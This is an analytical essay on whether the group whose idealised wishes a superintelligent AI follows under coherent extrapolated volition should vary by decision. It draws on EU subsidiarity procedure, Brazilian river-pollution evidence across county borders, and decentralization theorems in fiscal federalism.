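# Different publics for different decisions: nested, functional and issue-specific demoi as a model for whose idealised wishes an AI follows

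## Extrapolated volition and the choice of a public

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligent AI. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but only where those improved wishes agree. The group whose wishes the AI extrapolates and combines is called the extrapolation base. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which set out the idea, the base is every human alive, whatever the question. LessWrong's reference page of the same name, as of April 2026, still has the AI make its prediction for humanity as a whole.

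Ordinary government assigns different decisions to different publics. A town council settles the parking rules, a national parliament settles income tax, and hardly anyone thinks the two bodies should swap. Whether an extrapolation base could vary with the decision in the same way is a question about AI design, but most of the evidence comes from river basins, water districts, federations and courts.

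### What a person would want

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, contains the stock example of extrapolating a volition. Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator, which has lemonade but no orange juice. The friend thinks the person would want the lemonade if they knew this, and brings it. The friend has extrapolated the person's volition by modelling their mind, adding better information to the model and acting on the result.

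Missing facts are the easy case, but a person can also lack arguments or self-knowledge. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. In Arbital's example, a woman campaigning to outlaw green shoes would change her mind if she read a printout of her own emotions and saw how bitter she was towards the people who wear them. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to model people growing up in one another's company, since nobody forms their wishes alone.

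The further the AI extrapolates, the less anyone should trust the answer. Yudkowsky proposes three measures for this, which he admits are ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as with a man who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. The lemonade is at short distance, and a wish the person would find incomprehensible is at long distance. Yudkowsky thinks humans helping other humans should stop at short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running each other's lives. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision. He holds a powerful AI to a different standard, because he thinks a genie that explains why a wish is fatal and then grants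 it anyway has not helped.

### Coherence, and what happens without it

In the 2004 paper, coherence means strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that is not countered by strong disagreement. It rises as more people agree and as they hold the wish with more feeling or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. This differs from majority rule. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

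Yudkowsky also makes blocking an outcome easier than bringing one about. The AI needs relatively little consensus to rule out one narrow slice of the possible futures, because all the others remain available, but it needs a great deal to steer humanity into one narrow slice, because that closes off everything else. For the same reason, distance and spread weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose our remote future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that no one alive can follow. He writes that this is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes.

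Where wishes diverge, the AI is supposed to leave the options open and let people decide. In Arbital's example, the AI prevents people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that on reflection, but it leaves pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them. If wishes failed to cohere on anything, the cause would probably be a silly definition of "want", and the programmers should reconsider it. The AI itself should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

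When opinion is split, leaving options open is a neutral policy only if each person can take a different option, as with pizza. A valley either has a dam across it or it doesn't, so if an AI stands back, it in practice leaves the matter to whoever already holds power there.

Yudkowsky had doubts about the coherence rules before the paper was published. If every change needs broad agreement, so does any change to that requirement, and people could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He came to want compromise in writing rules, but not in writing the rules about rules. So he moved the coherence conditions out of the core of the design and into a list of optional features that humanity might later choose.

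### Why everyone alive

Yudkowsky argues for a base of all living humans partly on the grounds that the programmers who build a superintelligence are ordinary people and deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. He tests this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building one and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would advise them to extrapolate beyond their present selves and to include the whole world. They would have to give him the same advice, because they could hardly expect him to agree to include only Islam. If each side would recommend the same base to the other, neither has a reason to fight over the starting conditions.

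Arbital develops this into an argument about early agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. Before anyone has computed those volitions, Alice has no good way to persuade Carol that the AI should follow hers over Bob's, unless she can show that hers is more likely to match Carol's. In that case, they may as well extrapolate everyone. The group of all living people is a Schelling point, an option that people choose without conferring because each expects the others to choose it too.

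The base includes people with no power to object, such as small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. Ignoring them would be "jerkish", in Arbital's word. They will also live with the result, and their relatives might take offence. The dead, other mammals and possible minds elsewhere in the universe are excluded at first. If living people would, on reflection, want to include them, their extrapolated volitions can do so later, but including all mammals from the start could lock in a mistake.

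A commenter in the discussion attached to the entry doubted that giving equal weight to each living person is special. Others might propose weighting every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or people who would have existed in future generations, and a rich person might propose weighting by current influence. The commenter doubted that any of these proposals, including equal weight, is a strong Schelling point. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural method would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights do nearly the reverse, because they cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people best placed to wreck the agreement. Economic growth may resolve the dispute for people who just want a pleasant life, but it does less for people with preferences about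 the world at large, because satisfying any of those preferences takes resources away from the others.

This objection has some force. The entry now includes a procedure that would let the project's contributors vote to accept or reject the result, which partly answers the point about defection. But a veto for the builders is a concession to power, which equal weighting was supposed to avoid. The universal base is probably a better focal point than the commenter allows. Even *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a forum post that argues for extrapolating a chosen few, accepts that the universal base fully meets this criterion before proposing Nobel Prize winners, preferably excluding Peace Prize winners. Yudkowsky's answer to such proposals is that programmers who pick the wise are taking over the world by proxy.

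A different kind of trouble comes from letting everyone have a say about everyone. One version of CEV settles disagreements through a simulated parliament, in which delegates for all the extrapolated people bargain, and if the bargaining fails a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what this does when a few people sincerely want others to suffer, and Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note to the Arbital entry. Let 1% of people want a hell for everybody else, and let hell be 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Assume, generously, that any other dictator would bring heaven. The remaining 99% then expect from the lottery

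0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing at all. They would do better to hand the 1% every resource there is in exchange for being left unharmed. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from this lottery. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a forum post on the same flaw, suggests another repair: give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. Under that repair, how much someone's wishes count depends on what the wishes are about.

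### Letting the public change with the decision

Political theorists call the group entitled to decide a question together a demos (plural demoi), or more plainly a public. A vote cannot settle who belongs to the public, because every vote already presupposes one. In a ballot on whether Alsace should be French or German, the Alsatians alone might give a different answer from the two nations together, and a prior ballot on who should vote would need its own electorate. This is called the boundary problem. Yudkowsky remarks that the initial design of CEV would make no mention of who gets Alsace-Lorraine. It does not need to, because its base includes everyone alive for every decision, which reduces the boundary problem to borderline cases of "living human".

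The alternative is an assignment rule, a function B that maps each decision d to a public, the set of people B(d). For that decision, the AI extrapolates and combines only the wishes of the people in B(d). CEV is the special case in which B(d) is all living humans for every d.

Publics under such a rule can be nested, like a town inside a nation inside the world. Each person belongs to one unit at each level, so the rule only has to specify which level decides. The town sets its library's opening hours, the nation sets the school-leaving age, and everyone in the world decides on an ozone-layer treaty.

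A functional public consists of people who share an activity or a resource, wherever they live. All the crews who fish the same stock of herring form such a public. They may come from several countries and agree about nothing else, but each boat's catch reduces what is left for the rest, so they have an ongoing reason to decide together on net sizes and closed seasons.

An issue-specific public forms around a single decision. A proposed dam creates one out of the villagers whose houses it would flood, the farmers downstream who would lose or gain water, and the city households that would use the electricity. A bar's application to stay open until three in the morning creates a smaller one out of the neighbours within earshot, who stop being a public once the licensing decision is made.

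When outsiders care little about a town's affairs, CEV can favour the town's wishes without an assignment rule, because coherence depends on how strongly people hold a wish. A town's firm views on its library hours would outweigh the faint preferences of eight billion strangers. The two designs give different results when outsiders care a great deal. Suppose a hundred million people elsewhere have a deep and well-considered wish that the town's shops stay shut on the day of rest. In a global base that wish counts, and it may win if it survives extrapolation. A rule that assigns shop hours to the town would exclude it. Excluding outsiders seems better for shop hours, but when the matter is the town's treatment of a minority, as it was under Jim Crow, the outsiders' wishes may be the minority's only protection.

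The 2004 paper also contains a serious argument against writing any such rule at the start. Yudkowsky considers giving every individual their own wish in place of a collective one, and says this could make sense as a final arrangement but not as an initial one. Someone has to specify how to divide the volitions and how they interact. If the AI only ever consults them separately, no collective body can correct the division, and the programmers' mistakes become permanent. A collective volition can later split itself into individual ones, but these cannot recombine. The argument applies to towns and fisheries with little change.

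He treats his own picture of a good outcome with the same caution. He imagines humanity's volition choosing "a small set of universal background rules" that work rather like laws of nature. They would be few enough for a person to learn and would not dictate the details of individual lives, which leaves plenty of room for local publics. Yet he keeps the rules out of the initial design, arguing that they are guesses, that they add complexity, and that such features are harder to remove than to add. A defender of assignment rules could reply that a global base might delegate questions to local ones and keep the power to take them back. But the global base would then decide the limits of its own authority, a problem the German constitutional court has faced in another form.

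An assignment rule therefore needs more than a list of publics. Anyone designing such a scheme, whether for a water district or an AI, has to answer five questions. The answers for CEV illustrate each question.

1. What sets the public? In CEV the programmers do, once, for all decisions. Elsewhere it may be a border, a shared aquifer, an occupation or the reach of a decision's effects.
2. Who is inside? Every living human, including infants and people who have never heard of AI.
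3. How are their wishes combined? By coherence, weighted for strength and clarity, with a lower bar for preventing than for steering.
4. What limits the result? Very little. Yudkowsky declines to write in a bill of rights, because if he set down ten rights he would expect to get at least three wrong. He allows for a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and may switch the AI off but not adjust it.
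5. Who settles disputes about scope? The extrapolated population does, when it rewrites the design. It could extend membership to chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky concedes that 80% of humanity could also use that power to disenfranchise the other 20%.

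## Subsidiarity in the European Union

Subsidiarity is the best-known rule for assigning decisions to different levels of government. Under it, a decision stays with the smallest unit able to take it, unless a larger unit shows good reason to take it over. The principle has been in the European Union's treaties since Maastricht in the early 1990s. Since 2009, national parliaments have also been able to object formally that a proposed law belongs at their level, so there is a record of how often they object and what happens when they do.

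### From guilds to member states

Pius XI gave the classic statement of subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), a papal letter on the economy. He argued that individualism had destroyed most of the associations that used to stand between the individual and the state, leaving the state overwhelmed by the work they had once done. He called it gravely wrong to take from individuals what they can do by their own effort and give it to the community, and unjust to assign to a larger association what a smaller one can do. He thought the state would also benefit from leaving this work to smaller associations, because it could then concentrate on what only a state can do.

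He also conceded that conditions had changed and that only large associations could now do many things small ones had once done. The principle therefore protects a small body only while that body can do the work.

Many of the bodies he had in mind were not territorial. He wrote that people in the same trade form guilds as naturally as neighbours form towns. He wanted to rebuild those guilds as self-governing bodies in which employers and workers could deliberate separately on matters that particularly helped or hurt one side. Such a guild is a functional public containing smaller publics that form around particular questions. He knew that a state could take over such bodies, and he reported fears that, in a new system of state-recognised syndicates, the state was "substituting itself for free activity".

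The EU version keeps the presumption but applies it only to territorial levels. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, quoted in the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), exempts areas where the Union alone has authority, such as tariffs. In all other areas, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the proposal's aim, whether nationally, regionally or locally, and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

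The first test is whether the states' own efforts would fall short, and the second is whether the Union would do better. Suppose every country runs adequate driving exams, and a single European agency would run them a little more cheaply. The proposal for an agency fails the first test, so the savings don't matter. Now suppose no country can persuade its citizens to have more children, and the Union can't either. A proposal for the Union to try would pass the first test but fail the second.

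Both tests depend on how the aim is described, usually by the European Commission, the Union's executive, which drafts most of its laws. Member states might achieve safe river traffic on their own, but identical river-traffic systems everywhere are by definition beyond any state acting alone. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) includes a case that mixes the two kinds of reason. The Commission wanted common rules for the information services that guide shipping on inland waterways. It pointed out that over 75% of this transport in the EU crosses a border, which is a good reason for deciding together. It also argued that common rules would avoid fragmentation between national approaches, which is true of common rules on any subject. The Swedish parliament formally objected to the proposal.

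The same report gives other grounds for acting at EU level. No single country can afford a large space programme, and Frontex, the border agency, supplies staff and equipment that member states could not provide on their own. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026) lists further questions that officials ask, including whether one public's decision has harmful effects on people outside it (spillovers), whether a problem is widespread, and whether it has the same underlying cause across the Union. The last two are much weaker grounds, since each country can fill its own potholes even though potholes are widespread and frost causes many of them.

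### The early-warning procedure

National parliaments can challenge a draft law under the European Union's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016), which came in with the Lisbon Treaty. The procedure for a Commission proposal is as follows.

1. The Commission sends the draft to every national parliament at the same time as to the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit. The draft should contain a statement that lets readers check it against subsidiarity, with figures wherever possible.
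2. Each parliament, or either chamber of one, has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why the draft breaches subsidiarity. It consults regional parliaments where appropriate.
3. Every parliament has two votes, whatever the size of the country. A single-chamber parliament casts both, and in a two-chamber parliament each chamber has one. With 27 member states there are 54 votes.
4. If the objections reach one third of the votes (18), the Commission must review the draft. People call this a yellow card. For police and criminal-justice cooperation the threshold is one quarter (14). The Commission may then keep, amend or withdraw the draft, and must give reasons.
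5. If a majority (28) object to a proposal under the ordinary legislative procedure, they have shown an orange card. A Commission that still wants the law must justify it in writing. The proposal falls if 55% of the Council's members, or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament, agree that it breaches subsidiarity.

The eight-week period starts late enough to allow for translation. For a proposal dated 16 July 2025, the European Commission sent the notice that opened the period, *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2) to the Treaty on European Union* (2025), on 4 September, when every language version was ready. The Commission also suspends the period between 20 December and 10 January.

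The national parliaments cannot block a law by themselves at any step. The Commission reviews its own draft, and the Union's legislature decides whether to drop it, so the larger unit settles the dispute about scope. The German constitutional court has not entirely accepted this arrangement.

The European Parliament counted three yellow cards and no orange ones from 2009 to November 2025. The first, in 2012, was against a proposed regulation on the right to strike. National chambers complained that it put the right to strike and companies' economic freedoms on the same level. According to *More than one in three national Parliaments rejects the European Commission’s proposal*, a news report from the time, chambers in 12 member states objected, and their objections carried 19 votes, one more than the threshold. Each member state has two votes, so Denmark's single chamber counted for two, while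 the French Senate counted for one. The Commission withdrew the proposal.

The second card, in 2013, concerned a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept its proposal, but the member states never reached the unanimity it required. In 2017, 20 of them set up the office among themselves through a treaty mechanism called enhanced cooperation. This is the most interesting of the three outcomes for this report because the procedure offers a choice between two fixed levels, yet the dispute ended with a third public, made up of the states that wanted a prosecutor.

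The third yellow card, in 2016, was against new rules on posted workers, whose employers send them to another member state for a limited time. Parliaments in 11 states sent 14 reasoned opinions. The European Parliament concedes that they had no effect, and the directive became law in 2018. Leaving the decision to the national level would still not have settled which country should make it, because a preference for smaller units gives no way to choose between two states. When a Polish firm posts a builder to Belgium for six months, his wage matters to Belgium because it affects what Belgian builders can charge, and to Poland because it affects his income and his employer's business.

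National parliaments sent the European Commission 252 opinions in 2024, but only 14 were reasoned opinions, which object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity. The Brussels Times reports in *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025* that the total number of opinions rose to 453 in 2025, including 90 about the next long-term budget.

The small number of formal objections may mean that the Commission mostly proposes laws at the right level. The European Parliament points to short deadlines and opaque lawmaking, among other causes, and finds little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response to objections. It wants to extend the deadline from eight weeks to 12. The Commission answers that it already gives a joint reply once objections reach seven votes, and that changing the formal procedure would require a new treaty.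 Both explanations for the small number of objections are probably partly true, but with only one proposal withdrawn in sixteen years, a busy parliamentary committee has little reason to spend time on a reasoned opinion.

### What the Court reviews

The Court of Justice can annul a law that breaches subsidiarity. Under the Protocol, a member state may bring the case, for itself or on behalf of its parliament. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, may also bring a case if the treaty requires its advice on the law. The Protocol gives no such right to an individual town or region.

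The Court has dealt with these complaints briefly. One early case concerned a directive on the legal protection of biotechnological inventions. According to CVCE's *The exercise of powers*, an online collection on European integration, the Court held that member states could not achieve the aim by acting alone, and that the scale and effects of the action made the Community, as it then was, better placed to do so. The Court more or less restated the tests in Article 5(3) and declared each one met. The early-warning procedure has led to only two court cases, according to the European Parliament, and the judges found no breach in either. The Court appears never to have annulled a law on subsidiarity grounds alone.

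Judges have some reason to defer, because deciding whether 27 governments could achieve something "sufficiently" requires a forecast about policy, and elected politicians have already made one. But if the Court defers to that forecast, the political check is the only one left that could test the Commission's claims strictly, and it is weak.

### Who has to prove what

Andreas Føllesdal, a political philosopher, surveyed the arguments for subsidiarity in 1998 and returned to them in 2025. Da Silva and Weinstock report in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* that he found the leading justifications differ on which units count, when the presumption applies and what defeats it. He suspects that this ambiguity explains some of the principle's popularity. He highlights the conditions of necessity and efficiency, and the burden of proof depends on how each version of the principle combines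 them.

Pius XI's version of subsidiarity rests on necessity. Anyone who wants to move a task to a larger body has to show that the smaller one can't do it, and showing that the larger one would do it better isn't enough. The EU version requires the Commission to show both that the states fall short and that the Union would do better, which on paper is a heavier burden than either test alone. A version that rested on efficiency alone would hardly be a presumption in favour of the smaller body, since a town would keep its library only until someone showed that the county ran libraries better.

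The burden of proof can also fall on the smaller unit. Da Silva and Weinstock note that most definitions apply the presumption only to a unit capable of dealing with the problem. If the unit has to demonstrate this, and few local bodies can, a principle known for decentralising power will keep centralising it. Da Silva and Weinstock report the same tendency in practice. A.J. Wolthuis, a contributor to the journal issue they introduce, doubts that the EU meets the conditions under which any plausible version of subsidiarity applies.

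For an AI, the choice between these versions would matter more than the word "subsidiarity" in its instructions. The village would keep most questions if the AI had to show that the village couldn't handle them before consulting the nation, but most would go to the nation if the village first had to prove its competence to the AI.

### When the highest level is a company

All these versions assume that the larger unit is a government. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) drops that assumption. It restates the older teaching that higher authorities should not supplant individuals, families, local communities and the organisations between them and the state. It says this principle applies especially to the digital revolution, where "the highest level is not the State" but major economic and technological companies, because they monopolise the expertise, the data and the decisions that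 shape daily life, including who gets access to a service and what other people see.

This changes what people can achieve by objecting that a decision is made at the wrong level. A Danish voter overruled by a majority in Brussels can still vote for the European Parliament, but a platform's users have no vote in the company that runs it, because they are not a demos. Leo XIV therefore asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal. He expects states and transnational institutions to secure these, so that schools, associations and local communities have a voice. Protecting small bodies then requires fairly large public ones, which he allows for by treating state intervention as help that should not permanently replace the bodies it helps.

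His point applies to an AI that acts on idealised wishes. An assignment rule doesn't settle who writes the extrapolation procedure, and the developer who decides what "knowing more" or "thinking longer" means influences every village's answer. If ten thousand villages each consult the same model about their own affairs, they are formally independent, but the same model's tendencies shape the advice they all receive.

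Leo XIV also wants decisions taken close to the people concerned, so that nobody presents them with decisions "that have already been taken". An AI that works out what a village would want on reflection, and then does it, has taken the decision for the villagers, even if it got their wishes right. On this view, subsidiarity protects people's participation as well as the right result. An AI could respect it by giving the villagers the information and letting them decide, but then it would be following their actual, muddled wishes rather than their idealised ones.

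### When every small unit is competent

Read as an instruction to an AI, subsidiarity sets the public B(d) for a decision d as the smallest unit that meets four conditions:

1. It can judge the matter well enough.
2. The effects stay mostly inside it.
3. It is large enough to provide any shared good that the decision involves, as a town needs a certain number of residents to support a swimming pool.
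4. Its decision would not violate anyone's basic rights.

Today, many decisions meet the first condition because smaller communities lack the expertise to make them. A village of 400 people has no microbiologist and nobody who can design a history syllabus, so ministries decide which antibiotics its farmers may give their cattle and what its children learn in history. If an AI gave the village advice as good as either ministry's, lack of expertise would no longer be a reason to make these decisions at a higher level. The decision about antibiotics would still belong there, because resistant bacteria spread beyond the village. The history syllabus would mostly return to the village, except where the children have a right to learn something it would prefer to leave out.

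An AI following extrapolated volition models what the villagers would want if they understood the microbiology. Lack of local competence therefore cannot justify referring the question to a larger public, whether or not the real villagers are likely to get good advice. Only spillovers, shared goods and rights can justify it.

Removing a condition can shrink the smallest qualifying unit but can't enlarge it. Pius XI conceded that changed conditions had moved tasks to large associations because small ones couldn't cope. Those tasks would therefore start to return to smaller units, and some would go to individuals rather than villages. Yudkowsky's objection that separate volitions have no way to recombine would apply there, so the rule would need a way for small units to pass decisions back up.

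The EU's wording is less vulnerable to this than Pius XI's. Its second test counts only advantages that the Union has because of an action's scale or effects, so greater expertise in Brussels would not qualify. Ability also depends on equipment and money as well as skill. A well-advised country may still lack patrol boats or a rocket, and the Commission's grounds for Frontex and the space programme were largely about such means. The case for Union action there still holds because these are shared goods that no small unit can pay for, at least until AI makes boats and rockets very cheap.

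AI also weakens one of the usual reasons for keeping decisions local, which is a more awkward problem. That reason is local knowledge, which Da Silva and Weinstock list alongside local values and the democratic idea that the people most affected should have the most influence. An AI that models a valley as well as its farmers do can bring that knowledge to a distant capital as easily as it brings microbiology to the village. The case for local decisions then has to rest on values and influence. It probably should have rested on them anyway, since officials in the capital could know the valley perfectly and still want something different for it.

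Colin Rowe, another contributor to the same issue, would replace subsidiarity with a rule that does not depend on closeness. As Da Silva and Weinstock summarise it, a demos has a valid claim to authority over a subject if it needs that authority to meet specified needs and has "a collective, active, conceptualization" of the subject. An AI can't easily satisfy the second condition on a group's behalf. Crews who fish a herring stock and have argued about mesh sizes for years share an idea of what the question is, so they would have a claim under Rowe's rule. A village that has never discussed gene editing has no such shared idea, and an AI that extrapolated the villagers' wishes about it would be supplying the collective view along with the facts. The village might therefore have no claim, however well informed its extrapolated residents were.

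The three remaining grounds could also expand to cover every decision that the competence test released. An AI with a good enough model would find that the opening hours of a village bakery change the price of flour two countries away by a tiny fraction of a cent. If every spillover counts, every decision belongs to everyone alive, and the rule becomes CEV again. An AI that applied subsidiarity would need a threshold for how much a decision has to affect an outsider, and a way to measure that effect.

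## River pollution in Brazil and the matching of publics to spillovers

River pollution is a good test of whether publics fit the effects of their decisions, because one place's effect on the next can be measured by sampling the water. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used the rivers of Brazil, where county borders kept changing. The number of counties (municípios) rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 as districts broke away to form their own. Federal subsidies and lenient rules encouraged these splits, according to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026), until a constitutional amendment in 1996 effectively stopped new ones.

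A Brazilian county must meet federal and state minimum standards, but it can set stricter ones, fine polluters and decide where people may build. Water managers told Lipscomb and Mobarak that the building decisions matter most, especially whether a county lets people build houses without sewers close to a river. Sewage from these houses flows past the county's own voters if the houses are at the upstream end of the county, but past another county's voters if they are just above the point where the river leaves.

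### What a new border does to a river

Lipscomb and Mobarak first work out what a county would do if it cared only about its own residents. In the simplest version, people live evenly spaced along a river that leaves the county at point b. A household at point x gains u(q) from consuming q, pays c per unit, and puts one unit of pollution into the water for each unit it consumes. The pollution fades exponentially as it flows. The county then lets the household consume up to the point where

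u′(q) = c + 1 − e^(−(b − x))

The term after c is the harm that one more unit of pollution does to county residents between x and the border. It shrinks to zero where the river leaves the county, so the county allows the most pollution there. Suppose the river runs from 0 to 1 and the county is split at 0.5. For each unit of pollution from a household at 0.4, the old county counted about 0.45 units of harm, and the new one counts about 0.10. The count falls because most of the people the pollution reaches now vote in the other county, although the river carries it just as far as before.

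If counties behave like this, pollution should rise as a river nears the border where it leaves a county, and rise faster the closer it gets. New emissions should drop once the river enters the next county. A stretch of river should also get dirtier when more borders cross it.

To test this, Lipscomb and Mobarak used quarterly readings from 372 pairs of monitoring stations between 1990 and 2007. Their main measure was biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen used to break down the organic matter in a litre of water. Sewage raises this demand. They compared each place with itself before and after a county split moved the nearest border, because small counties differ from large ones in many ways that would have made comparing one river with another misleading.

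Pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% for every kilometre closer a river came to its exit from the county, and by about 3% for every extra border it crossed. In one estimate the rise steepened from 1.4% per kilometre at ten kilometres from the exit to 2.0% at one kilometre, although a more flexible test could not rule out a steady rise. The evidence that new emissions drop past the border is also statistically weaker. At a typical station, splitting a county adds one border and cuts the distance to the exit from six kilometres to three. This raises oxygen demand there by about 9%, from 3.5 to 3.9 milligrams per litre, just below the level at which water becomes unfit for recreation.

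Counties don't split at random, and if fast-growing districts tend to break away, the water near new borders would get worse even if the borders had no effect. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore allowed each place its own trend over time. They also reran the analysis as if the splits had happened earlier. Each imaginary border came with about 2% more pollution, which was not significant and was well below the figure for a real border. When they controlled directly for the decision to split, an extra border crossing raised pollution by about 5%, but the effect of distance to the exit was no longer statistically significant.

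The most persuasive check uses mud, because a county can choose where sewage enters a river but has little control over where soil washes off the fields. Measures of suspended and dissolved matter showed no systematic pattern around county borders.

Studies of the United States have found similar effects. *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman, 2005) estimates that free riding by states that had taken over enforcement of the Clean Water Act lowered water quality by 4%. *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* (Hatfield and Kosec) finds dirtier air in metropolitan areas with more local governments, using natural topography to isolate the effect of the number of governments.

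Brazil may still have been right to let its counties split, since Lipscomb and Mobarak measured one harm from splitting and did not weigh it against the benefits. The new counties had larger combined budgets than the old ones and invested more per person, and they may have served their residents better. Each split also needed a referendum in both halves of the old county, but people downstream in other counties had no vote.

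### Olson's fiscal equivalence

In the model, each county makes sensible decisions for its own residents, but the river still gets dirtier because many of the people affected have no part in those decisions. The standard remedy is fiscal equivalence, which Olson (1969) named in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*. It requires that the same people benefit from a public service, pay for it and decide on it. *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* gives a geographical version, in which the area that benefits from a policy should coincide with the territory of the government that runs and finances it.

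A public can be too large as well as too small. If a whole county pays for a harbour wall that protects one fishing village, the inland majority may vote it down even though the wall is worth far more to the village than it costs. So fiscal equivalence, unlike subsidiarity, has no built-in preference for small units. As an assignment rule, it sets B(d) as the people whom decision d affects, however many there are.

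For a river, that public is roughly the population of its basin. Brazil has been setting up basin committees, in which governments at all levels, water users and civil society groups negotiate over the river. Lipscomb and Mobarak report that pollution rises by about 2.1% for every kilometre closer to the exit without a committee, but by only 0.3% with one. They call this merely suggestive, and the evidence is thin, because the readings taken with a committee in place come from 23 stations and the difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error. They also report that the border effect disappears when neighbouring mayors belong to the same party, but their coefficients don't seem to support this. Pollution rises by 3.0% per kilometre when the mayors belong to different parties, and sharing a party changes that by only about 0.1 of a percentage point.

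A decision can take account of outsiders' interests without making them members. In a variant of the model, the upstream county gives the people downstream half as much weight as its own residents, and the break at the border is then hard to see. People who knew more and had thought longer might well care that much about their neighbours. If so, an AI extrapolating only the upstream county's wishes would allow much less pollution than the real county does. But this depends on what the upstream residents turn out to want, and the people downstream might reasonably prefer to be members.

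### Oates's decentralization theorem

Wallace Oates's decentralization theorem of 1972 is the economists' classic reason for not always choosing the largest public, even though that would be the safest way to include everyone affected. The theorem applies when providing a service centrally saves no money and no district's choice affects another. Under those conditions, total welfare is at least as high, and usually higher, when each district has the level of service that suits it than when all districts have the same level.

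Lockwood (2005), in *Fiscal Decentralization*, sets out the assumptions the argument needs. Both levels of government are benevolent, in that each maximises the welfare of its own residents. Neighbouring districts can't bargain their way to a better result, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. The central government has to provide the same amount everywhere. Under these assumptions, local choice is better when districts differ and there are no spillovers, and central choice is better when districts are identical and there are spillovers. The interesting cases have both differences and spillovers.

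Suppose two towns face each other across a lake, and each decides how many summer weekends to open its shore to speedboats. Opening for x weekends gives town A a benefit of 4x − x²/2 and town B a benefit of 8x − x²/2, so A would ideally open for 4 weekends and B for 8. Noise crosses the lake, so each weekend that one town opens reduces the other town's benefit by k.

If each town decides alone, A opens for 4 weekends and gains 8, while B opens for 8 and gains 32. The 12 weekends of noise cost 12k between them, so total welfare is

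40 − 12k

If a joint authority has to set one number for both towns, the total is 12x − x² − 2kx. This is highest at x = 6 − k, where it equals

(6 − k)²

If the authority can set a different number for each town, it chooses 4 − k for A and 8 − k for B. For k up to 4, where A closes its shore altogether, this gives

40 − 12k + k²

| Harm per weekend (k) | Each town decides alone | One number for both | A number for each |
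|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 28 | 25 | 29 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | −8 | 4 | 8 |

The single number beats separate choices only when k exceeds 2, which is half the gap between the towns' ideals. Even then, B may be worse off: at k = 3, the single number raises total welfare from 4 to 9 but cuts B's from 20 to 10.5. Setting a number for each town is never worse than separate choices, and the improvement of k² is split evenly, so neither town loses.

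Oates's case for local choice therefore depends on the assumption that a central government would choose the same policy for every town. Lockwood thinks this assumption is doubtful even for ordinary governments, since American federal spending per head varies between states, and British ministers use a complex formula to fit grants to local conditions. The assumption is even less plausible for an AI that can model every resident of both towns. Such an AI could consult everyone around the lake and still let B have twice as many weekends as A. When nothing spills over, it would choose what the towns would have chosen for themselves, so the theorem gives no reason to narrow the extrapolation base.

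The AI needs a reasonable estimate of the harm. Suppose it estimates that each weekend does h of harm to the other town, when the true harm is k. Its choices then lose (h − k)² compared with the best possible ones, while separate choices, which ignore the harm, lose k². The joint choice is therefore better as long as h is less than twice k. If the AI underestimates the harm, it still does no worse than the towns would alone, but if it overestimates the harm by more than a factor of two, the towns would do better deciding separately.

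Since both towns gain from the tailored numbers, they could also agree on them without a joint authority. An AI that made negotiation easy could let two separate publics reach the same result as a combined one. This works on the lake because each town suffers from the other's noise. On a river the harm only flows downstream, so an upstream county gains nothing by cleaning up and would want the downstream county to pay it to do so. If the publics stayed separate and bargained, the upstream county would be free to pollute by default, whereas a combined public could decide that the polluter should pay.

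### When representatives bargain

Central governments do get local matters wrong, even if uniformity isn't the cause. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, blame cost sharing. When all districts pay for what each one receives, their interests conflict, and locally elected representatives bring that conflict into the legislature.

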